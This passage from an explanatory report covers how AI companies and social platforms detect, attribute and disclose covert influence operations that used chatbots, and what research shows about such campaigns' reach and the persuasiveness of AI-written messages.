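Outside investigators can correct a company's conclusions. OpenAI first placed Stop News in Category Three on the Breakout Scale because British organisations, including a church and a school, seemed to have formed partnerships with its websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited flaws in the organisations' websites to post the partnership announcements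 themselves. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such findings routinely, as social media companies have learned to do, so that researchers and other firms can follow up. Regular reports would make trends easier to see, especially if companies explained how they chose the cases.

### Private conversations and unknown error rates

Platform investigators can do much of their work with public posts, but an AI company has to examine conversations that users expect to be private. People use chatbots to draft complaints, discuss their politics and translate messages from relatives. Someone who studies propaganda may paste in the same material as someone who produces it. Operators also upload other people's correspondence, such as the archived messages in the MEK case, so an investigation can also expose the campaign's targets.

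Automated summaries reduce how much staff have to read, but software still processes the conversations, and investigators need the details before they can accuse anyone. Both companies also share findings with authorities, so a mistaken flag could have worse consequences than a lost account, particularly for a dissident who resembles a campaign operator because they use a VPN and several identities for safety. The case for monitoring is strongest when several independent signs point to organised deception, and much weaker when the only evidence is a user's political opinion.

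Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an error rate for its detection of influence operations. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, but does not give separate figures for these operations. Outsiders also do not know how many accounts the classifiers flag for influence operations, or how many of those accounts are cleared by investigators. On a large service, even a very low error rate could put thousands of innocent people under suspicion, as with detectors of fake accounts.

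The share of campaigns that the companies miss is also unknown. Anthropic needed outside tips to find two of its nine published operations, which suggests that its own systems had overlooked them or not yet reached them. Nine published cases are too small and selective a sample to estimate the share missed. A company could estimate it better by asking an independent team to run invented campaigns on its models, without publishing any of the output, and then reporting how many its investigators found and how many genuine users they mistakenly flagged.

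## How campaigns are attributed, removed and disclosed

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who runs or pays for a campaign. Accounts that act together give a platform a reason to investigate, but their coordination does not show who is behind them. A platform can usually remove fake accounts without attribution, but a prosecutor or a government that wants to impose sanctions needs to identify a person or organisation.

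### From a cluster to a name

Technical evidence, such as login addresses, devices, payment details and servers, is useful for linking accounts to one another or to a place, though operators can disguise their location. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) describes the limits of this evidence, drawing on her years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed networks that platforms had removed. Twitter might conclude from login records that a network was operating from China, but the records did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

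Behavioural evidence, such as working hours, favourite targets and recurring phrases, can connect new accounts to a known campaign. In October 2026 Graphika linked accounts posing as American voters to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign. One account it flagged had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American material. According to *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026), Graphika could not tell whether the account had been hijacked or sold, or whether its original owner had lost control of it some other way.

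Documents such as contracts, invoices and internal reports are the most direct evidence of who was involved in a campaign. They can also be misleading, because staff exaggerate their results and a rival can forge documents.

Even if documents identify a firm, its client could be a ministry, a party or a business. Some firms also promote a government's views in the hope that it will hire them. Meta reports that operators now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries, so accounts may log in from a country where neither the firm nor its client is based.

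Each step from account to firm to client adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure which country a campaign comes from. If they are right, they are 80 per cent sure which firm ran it, and if they are right about that too, they are 70 per cent sure that a particular ministry paid. The probability that all three conclusions are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. A headline that names the ministry would therefore present as fact a claim that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

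The standard American intelligence agencies use for attribution defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The agencies separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence. Companies use much the same terms, usually without giving probabilities.

### Removal and the alternatives

Platforms can remove accounts quickly, but operators can replace them. After years of removals, the people behind Doppelgänger split their work into several smaller campaigns, some aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes were probably being stored for later use as "pre-aged inventory". Meta says enforcement generally displaces operators, raising their costs without stopping them permanently.

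A company can instead make material harder to find. In May 2026, Google barred 22 domains linked to a pro-China campaign from Google News and from Discover, its feed of recommended articles, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). The sites stayed online but lost a source of readers. Google can also close advertising accounts, as it did with one in a Pakistani network. Losing income matters much more to operators seeking profit than to one with a state budget.

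Labels leave a post in place and tell readers more about it. In urgent cases, X may label posts that break its election rules, and users can request a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Since November 2025, X has also shown where accounts are based. DiResta describes how this exposed several people posing as American patriots as foreigners, including "MAGAMom1776", who was in Nigeria. But an account's location doesn't show who, if anyone, hired the person running it. Someone in Lagos who poses as a Trump supporter may only want a share of X's advertising revenue.

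Governments can go further and seize the infrastructure behind a campaign. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. Staff at the Russian broadcaster RT had developed software that used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated the resulting bot farm. The operators had registered accounts with email addresses on the two domains, so the seizure removed one way of making more. The government searched the accounts under a warrant but did not seize them, and X voluntarily suspended those that remained. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published a description of the software so that other platforms could look for it.

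This attribution is unusually specific because investigators could compel companies to hand over records. But it rests on affidavits, sworn statements that no defendant has challenged at trial.

Prosecution puts names and evidence on the public record, but often does little else when the defendants are abroad. In 2018 Mueller charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, and none of the 13 has stood trial in the United States. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators for videos. Several of the commentators said they had not known where the money came from, and an indictment can warn unwitting participants like these even if nobody goes to prison.

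### What platforms disclose

Meta publishes the most detail of the four large platforms. Its case studies describe where a network came from and whom it targeted, and it shares technical indicators on the code-hosting site GitHub. It has counted campaigns from 81 countries aimed at 135. Qualified researchers can study data from removed networks in an archive, according to Meta's entry on disinfocode.eu. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the reports would come out twice a year instead of quarterly, which Meta attributed to new EU reporting duties. The reports' labels can now mislead, because the one for the "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half.

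Google publishes a quarterly list of the influence operations it has removed. Its *TAG Bulletin* (2025), named after the company's Threat Analysis Group, became the *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) but kept the same format. A typical entry gives the number of YouTube channels removed, their language and their political slant. Thirteen of the 34 entries for April 2026 name no country of origin. One entry for May covers 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticised another, but the entry names neither party. Linking channels to a country is therefore a much weaker claim than accusing its government. Google is occasionally more precise, as with 505 channels that it tied to a Russian consulting firm.

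TikTok's reports on covert networks give each network's location, intended audience, and numbers of accounts and followers, but little of the underlying evidence.

X has changed the most, because it no longer publishes datasets of removed accounts as Twitter did. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk took over, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted that year's American midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team and the Atlantic Council found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, had received no likes. Outsiders cannot make that kind of finding from X's recent announcements. In October 2026 X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, but it did not reveal how many belonged to each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

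| Company | What it publishes in 2026 | What is usually missing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Detailed case studies and technical indicators | The posts, except for approved researchers | Twice a year instead of quarterly |
| Google | Quarterly lists of channels and domains removed or blocked | Account names, evidence and reach | New title, same format |
| TikTok | Origin, audience, accounts and followers of each network | Posts and most of the evidence | Separate reports on covert networks since 2024 |
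| X | Occasional announcements | Operators, reach and data | No more public datasets |

Companies can also ignore what others disclose. In late 2023 Meta named 90 accounts on X linked to Chinese, Russian and Iranian networks it had removed, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. DiResta said in 2024 that earlier cooperation between researchers and platform teams "seems to have ground to a halt", in a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald.

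### OpenAI's report on data centres

Companies choose which campaigns to publicise, and sometimes they have a stake in the subject. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI found the results on X, where accounts that were probably fake had posted them with links to genuine news stories about the electricity market.

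The users had also uploaded internal work reports, including one about avoiding detection on Facebook. OpenAI judged that they were probably part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. It did not claim that Beijing had ordered the campaign. The second group, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, included a user who called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated commenters. The group used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its members worked for.

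Neither campaign appeared to spread beyond its own accounts, and most posts received little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in Category One on the Breakout Scale. A CyberScoop article gives the campaigns ratings of One and Two, which still indicate very little impact.

CyberScoop points out that OpenAI "is not a neutral party". The company needs data centres, and accounts connected to the second campaign had also spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. But its main finding, that nobody had listened to the Chinese accounts, went against its interest, since a company trying to discredit its critics would be unlikely to emphasise this. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that the campaign showed no sign of success.

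The conflict is easier to see in OpenAI's choice of subject and wording. It called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", and wrote that the accounts "claimed" data centres were raising prices. TechSpot objected that prices really were rising, citing a Bloomberg finding of increases of up to 267 per cent in areas near data centres. The posts came from false identities whether or not they were accurate.

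An unsuccessful campaign can still reveal what its operator wants. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, compares the campaign against data centres to one in 2022, when Chinese accounts posing as Texans opposed rare-earth processing plants. That precedent makes it plausible that China has an interest in blocking American industry, but it doesn't show how many real opponents of data centres the accounts influenced.

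### How genuine critics came under suspicion

Industry figures were already accusing their opponents before OpenAI published. In May the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was developing a vast data centre in Utah, said his team had found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), reporters who checked found that one supposed cell was a consultancy for Democratic candidates, which said nobody paid it to post about the project. The other, the Alliance for a Better Utah, was accused of receiving millions from the Chinese Communist Party. Its tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, close to its average for the previous decade.

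In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), AI industry groups conceded that they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. Graphika, which had followed the subject for a year, found that Americans led the online opposition to data centers. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, whose operators may only have wanted to make money.

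After OpenAI's report, the accusers could point to a real case, though a small one. The day it was published, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centres. A subheading in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* attributed the campaign to "state-backed Chinese hackers", although OpenAI had described a private contractor and had not reported any hacking by it. As a report is retold, its uncertainty can gradually be lost, and people who share a campaign's opinion can start to look like its agents.

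### X's action of August 2026

On 27 August X announced that it had identified a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. DiResta calls this the company's first public takedown in years. About 200 of the accounts, or 0.1 per cent, had posted against AI data centres, and X did not describe what the others were doing. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that the announcement did not name the operators, explain the evidence for a Chinese link or give figures for reach.

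Linvill, the Clemson researcher, found some of the missing information by searching for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, in the data his team keeps from suspended X accounts. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. All the posts dated from January, and each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Some of the material matched the campaign OpenAI had reported in June. X's announcement therefore concerned a campaign that had apparently lasted a few days and ended seven months earlier.

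Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts". His data don't quite show this, because people can read a post without liking or sharing it. He also identified fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and those using other hashtags may have done better, though nothing published so far suggests that they did. X's announcement, by comparison, received 3.2 million views.

Musk owns X as well as AI businesses that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest". Linvill's check is more persuasive because it came from outside the industry. It supports both the claim that the accounts were part of a campaign and the conclusion that hardly anyone responded to them.

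The figure of 200,000 does not measure how many Americans oppose data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, quoted in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), 61 per cent opposed new ones in their area. That was 12 percentage points more than in February and March, after the known posts had stopped.

### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, a court had to act before anyone had established who was responsible. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled poorly, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, but his videos had spread widely on TikTok in the final weeks.

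On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, a user called "bogpr" who had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu, and more than 100 influencers who had joined a campaign with a common hashtag. The services compared these methods to Russian operations elsewhere and called Romania a target of Russian hybrid attacks. The published summaries contained little evidence connecting the TikTok campaign to a Russian operator.

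Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election, while second-round voting was already under way abroad. It found that the campaign had manipulated voters and denied candidates equal opportunity by using digital technology and AI opaquely and unlawfully, and by using undeclared funding. The court did not have to identify a foreign state to rule on these grounds, and undeclared payments break Romanian electoral law whatever their source.

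On 20 December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition and a rival of Georgescu. The party had hired an agency, which used an online marketplace to recruit influencers to describe the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Commenters on the videos then named Georgescu. The party acknowledged hiring the agency but denied that it had meant to help him.

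This finding undermines one of the clearest apparent parallels with Russian methods. It does not explain the 25,000 accounts or the payments by "bogpr", whom prosecutors later identified as a Romanian businessman and arrested. In September 2025 prosecutors also said they had found evidence of a Russian campaign. A Romanian party, a Romanian donor and Russian operators may therefore all have contributed, whether or not they knew about one another. The evidence for Russian direction is harder for outsiders to check than the evidence for domestic money, which is specific and public.

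In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It said such decisions should set out the violations and the evidence precisely. But investigating a campaign until it is fully attributed can take years, and by then a president would already be in office. Romania held a new election in May 2025. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan won.

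The European Commission opened a case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 to examine whether the company properly assessed and limited the risks to the election, particularly from manipulation of its recommendation system and from paid political content. TikTok bans political advertising, but the ban is of little use if the company doesn't notice that influencers have been paid. The Commission can decide the case without knowing who paid the influencers.

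### The Russian bots that had not fallen silent

Rumours about who runs a group of accounts can spread much faster than anyone can investigate them. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet because they were Russian bots. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views.

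The most cited chart came from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, which has nothing to do with social media accounts.

Graphika then counted posts in the communities in the claims. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. But in the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. None of the communities had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

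The check refutes the claim that these communities went silent, but it cannot prove that they contain no Russian accounts, because an operator does not have to use Yandex's servers. It also depends on Graphika's own map of who belongs to each community. Still, it includes a comparison with earlier weeks, which the viral posts lacked. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a chart of falling AfD activity that named neither a platform nor a source, and the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim.

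### The dispute over American institutions

The US government once had several units that could have helped check such claims. Lesser (2025), an analyst at FDD, lists three that it closed or dismantled within a year: the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. He argues that it is now unclear who, if anyone, is in charge of countering foreign operations.

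The units' critics regard this as the end of a censorship system. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor to the Global Engagement Center in April 2025, he accused it of silencing Americans. The critics' best argument is that a company may treat a suggestion as an order when it comes from officials who can regulate or sue it. Officials who pass requests through a university could also achieve what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove content about Covid-19. Foreign campaigns also borrow the opinions of real Americans, so a search for these campaigns can easily catch those Americans too.

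Defenders reply that the units shared information about foreign governments and left decisions to the platforms. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, promoted documents that she said proved "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which DiResta helped to run. According to DiResta, the Global Engagement Center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership passed nine on to platforms, which ignored some of what it sent them. None of the tips included a request to censor anything.

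DiResta is a party to the dispute, but she links to the full documents, so readers can check her count. The count is a good answer to the specific charge about these tips, but it does not settle when official contact becomes coercion. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), when it rejected a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue.

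Rogers welcomed X's takedown in August as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta responded that exposing networks was exactly what Stanford and the old Twitter used to do. Both sides therefore accept that companies should publicise foreign campaigns, but they disagree about what role officials and universities should have.

### Researchers' access to data

Academic researchers have lost much of the public data they relied on. Twitter once gave them cheap or free bulk access to posts, which X replaced with expensive subscriptions. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, and replaced it with a more restricted library. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, has been wound down.

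Researchers can still do some work with less data. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Patrick Warren, who runs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub with Linvill, described how the team tracked false stories that President Zelenskyy had made luxury purchases. Instead of collecting millions of posts, they used commercial tools to count how many mentioned Zelenskyy and how many also mentioned a word such as "yacht". They read only a sample in full. This works for a story with an unusual keyword, but counts alone cannot show which accounts acted together. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want an independent observatory to pool evidence across platforms.

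### What EU law requires

The EU requires some of this access by law. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must also undergo independent audits, keep a searchable archive of advertisements and give eligible researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data, such as technical records. The research must concern risks in the EU, which would exclude a study of Malaysian voters alone.

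The law does not ban influence operations or tell platforms which accounts to remove. It entitles people whom a platform removes to a statement of reasons and an appeal, which protects those removed by mistake. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The same month, the US State Department accused five Europeans of pressing American platforms to censor and barred them from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law.

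Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied in full since 10 October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular groups. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them with personal data, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements in the three months before an election. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

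These rules can cover paid influencers as well as conventional advertisements, so a campaign like the one in Romania would now have to name its sponsor. A covert operator will not comply, but an agency or marketplace that has to ask who is paying may turn the client away, or at least keep a record that investigators can use.

From 2 August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules also require AI providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, although systems already on the market have more time to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. LKM's invented journalists would clearly violate the spirit of that exception, but an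 agency with a real editor could probably rely on it. The marking rule may be more useful against covert operators because it binds the AI company, which has no reason to hide, but operators can defeat these marks in the same ways as other watermarks.

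## Whether campaigns change beliefs

To change public opinion, a campaign has to reach real people and change the beliefs of enough of them, for long enough, to matter. Finding out who ran a campaign does not show whether it persuaded anyone. The companies that remove campaigns usually have some information about reach, but most of the evidence on belief comes from experiments in which researchers, not covert operators, supplied the messages.

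### How far published campaigns spread

Most of the campaigns that companies have exposed found hardly any audience. OpenAI reported on five operations in May 2024 and put none of them above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Anthropic rated eight cases in 2026, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It found that most of the material drew little or no engagement from real people.

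OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives unusually full figures for the Russian operation of that name. Its main X account had 172 followers, and no post on it had more than four reposts. Its AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each on TikTok and YouTube. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, or about 5,100 each, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. View counts don't show how long people watched.

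OpenAI's Ben Nimmo described the problem in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024). AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, he said, but they still need a credible way to get it to people. The later cases fit this description, because the ones that spread furthest used somebody else's audience:

| Operation | How it reached people | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Its own websites and social media accounts | Two |
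| Bogus Bylines, comments | Batches of social media comments | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Real news and opinion sites | Four |
| Central African Republic | An FM radio station and local news outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Schools, the press and a politician's reaction | Five |

### Bogus Bylines

An Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" placed almost 100 articles in real outlets under seven invented names. The operators also posted social media comments on the same subject, the war between the United States and Iran, which allows a rare comparison of the two methods. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the articles Four and the comments Two. The operators used ChatGPT for both, so access to AI does not explain the difference.

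*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the articles got past editors. The invented writers, among them Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison, mostly claimed to be Americans with an interest in human rights and conflict. Several had social media profiles, and ChatGPT wrote Harrison's professional biography. An editor who looked up one of these names might find earlier articles and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another. The operators also had ChatGPT check a draft against a publication's submission guidelines.

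One of Hoskins's columns appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with articles for years. He thought the column suited his readers and, because he trusted PeaceVoice, did not check who the author was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and it later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

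The profiles contained clues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency page placed Hoskins's account in Iran, and that X's showed a connection through a West Asian version of its Android app. Yet the articles appeared from July 2025 until October 2026, when OpenAI exposed the operation.

The rating of Four is good evidence that the articles spread beyond the operators' own accounts, but no published figure shows how many people read them. An outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers may have only a few thousand readers for a particular opinion column. Many of the articles' readers probably agreed with them already, since the outlets included Middle East Monitor and the community pages of Daily Kos, a progressive American site.

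Mina also points out that a criticism of American policy can be reasonable even if its author does not exist. Readers who accepted such an argument were wrong about who wrote it, but not necessarily about the war. A survey of their opinions would therefore miss part of the deception.

### Radio and state media

Anthropic found the widest genuine reach in cases where state media carried the material. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator supplied Radio Lengo Songo with material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Listeners would have heard it as ordinary national programming. Anthropic does not estimate how many people listened.

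Four other accounts belonged to people who produced material for Russian state media. They included the former editor of Sputnik Moldova and a contractor who turned Telegram posts into Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service. An employee of a state outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, some of which went on air. Anthropic matched one text exactly to a post on Sputnik Africa's X account, and another to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, and this is the only one of its nine cases that it did not rate.

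These outlets had audiences before their staff used Claude, and the staff would have given those audiences much the same message without it. The reach therefore came from the broadcaster, while AI let one employee produce more. People who follow Sputnik itself also know, or can easily find out, that it is Russian. The covert part was how the material was then redistributed. The former Sputnik editor's stories passed through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, so that a single claim seemed to have several independent confirmations. The Spanish articles also fed a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent.

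### Why caught campaigns are not a fair sample

These cases are weak evidence that most covert campaigns fail, because investigators find only the campaigns that leave traces. A careless operator may be both easier to catch and worse at attracting an audience. AI companies also ban some operators before they have had time to build an audience, so the low reach of those campaigns is partly a result of detection.

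Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns reach a substantial audience. If investigators catch half of the 80 failures but only a quarter of the 20 successes, they will publish 40 failures and five successes. Successes would then make up 11 per cent of published cases, although their true share is 20 per cent. Published cases could also overstate the share of successes, because a campaign that reaches millions of people attracts more journalists and researchers than one that reaches ten, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

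### Russian accounts in American feeds

The most detailed research on the effects of real exposure concerns the Internet Research Agency, which worked without generative AI. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2020) reports two surveys of the same 1,239 Republicans and Democrats, taken about a month apart. Twitter told the researchers which respondents had interacted with the agency's accounts. The researchers found that these interactions had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people most likely to interact with the accounts used Twitter often, were very interested in politics and mostly followed people who shared their views.

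That study began a year after the election, covered a short period and came after Twitter had removed many of the accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 campaign itself in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves from April 2016 and collected the posts that appeared in those users' feeds, so they could compare what each person thought before and after eight months of possible exposure.

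The agency's posts seem to have reached many Americans, but most had few or none in their feeds. Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the posts in their Twitter feeds. But 1 per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four posts a day from the agency, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media, while the median respondent had none from the agency.

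By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the respondents' exposure to the posts came from reposts by ordinary accounts they followed. The posts also went mainly to people who needed little persuading, since strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

The researchers then looked for changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and in their general ideology. They also measured how far apart respondents thought the two candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these measures, or between exposure and respondents' choice of candidate.

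### What a null result can exclude

Finding no significant effect is not the same as showing that there was none. A study with ten participants would find no significant effect of almost anything. Eady and colleagues therefore used equivalence testing, which asks how large an effect the data can rule out. The researcher chooses a limit, δ, and checks whether the whole plausible range around the estimate lies inside it:

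−δ < b − 1.645 × SE and b + 1.645 × SE < δ

Here b is the estimated effect and SE is its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If b is 0.05 standard deviations and SE is 0.08, the range runs from −0.08 to 0.18, so the data rule out an effect larger than 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

Eady and colleagues could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 outcomes. If people's changes of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25 points, that limit would be five points. The study is therefore strong evidence that the agency's tweets did not transform the opinions of people who had them in their feeds. It does not rule out a small average shift, and most political advertisers would consider a shift of two or three points a success.

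The study is also limited by how few respondents were heavily exposed. By its own figures, about 15 respondents had some 470,000 of the Russian posts in their feeds. The heavily exposed respondents were mostly committed Republicans, and the result might have differed if the posts had gone to undecided voters. The study counted posts that respondents may not have read, and including unread posts would make any effect on actual readers look smaller.

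Both studies are observational, meaning that the researchers did not decide who saw the posts. People who already agreed with the agency's accounts were more likely to encounter them. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* gives this self-selection as a possible reason for the null result in Bail's study. It also cites a working paper with a different result, in which Twitter users contacted by the agency's bots changed the frequency and tone of their tweets. The working paper treats this as a correlation, and people's tweets can change without their views changing.

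Eady and colleagues studied posts on one platform and did not analyse images or videos separately. Their result does not cover the agency's Facebook pages or the emails that Russian hackers stole and released. People can also react to the campaign itself, for example by distrusting an election after hearing that foreigners interfered. Comparing users who did and did not have the posts in their feeds would miss this effect, since both groups heard the same news.

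### Experiments with AI-written messages

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection into exposure because researchers decide at random who sees a message. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 8,221 Americans to test the kind of article that covert operations publish. They took six articles from Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones arguing for the same claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

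Of people who had read no article on a claim, 24.4 per cent agreed with it, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's articles persuaded about as many people as the originals. Most of the claims were obscure, so many participants probably had no opinion beforehand, and it is easier to get people to accept an unfamiliar claim than to change their minds about a subject they know.

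Later studies used conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a paper in Science by Kobi Hackenburg and others, reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent further than a single message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 52 per cent further. When the researchers contacted some participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

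*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested chatbot conversations about candidates in real elections with 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had been hearing about Trump for years.

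The newest experiments compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person. They discussed the policy, except for a control group, who chatted about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

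| Persuader | Shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
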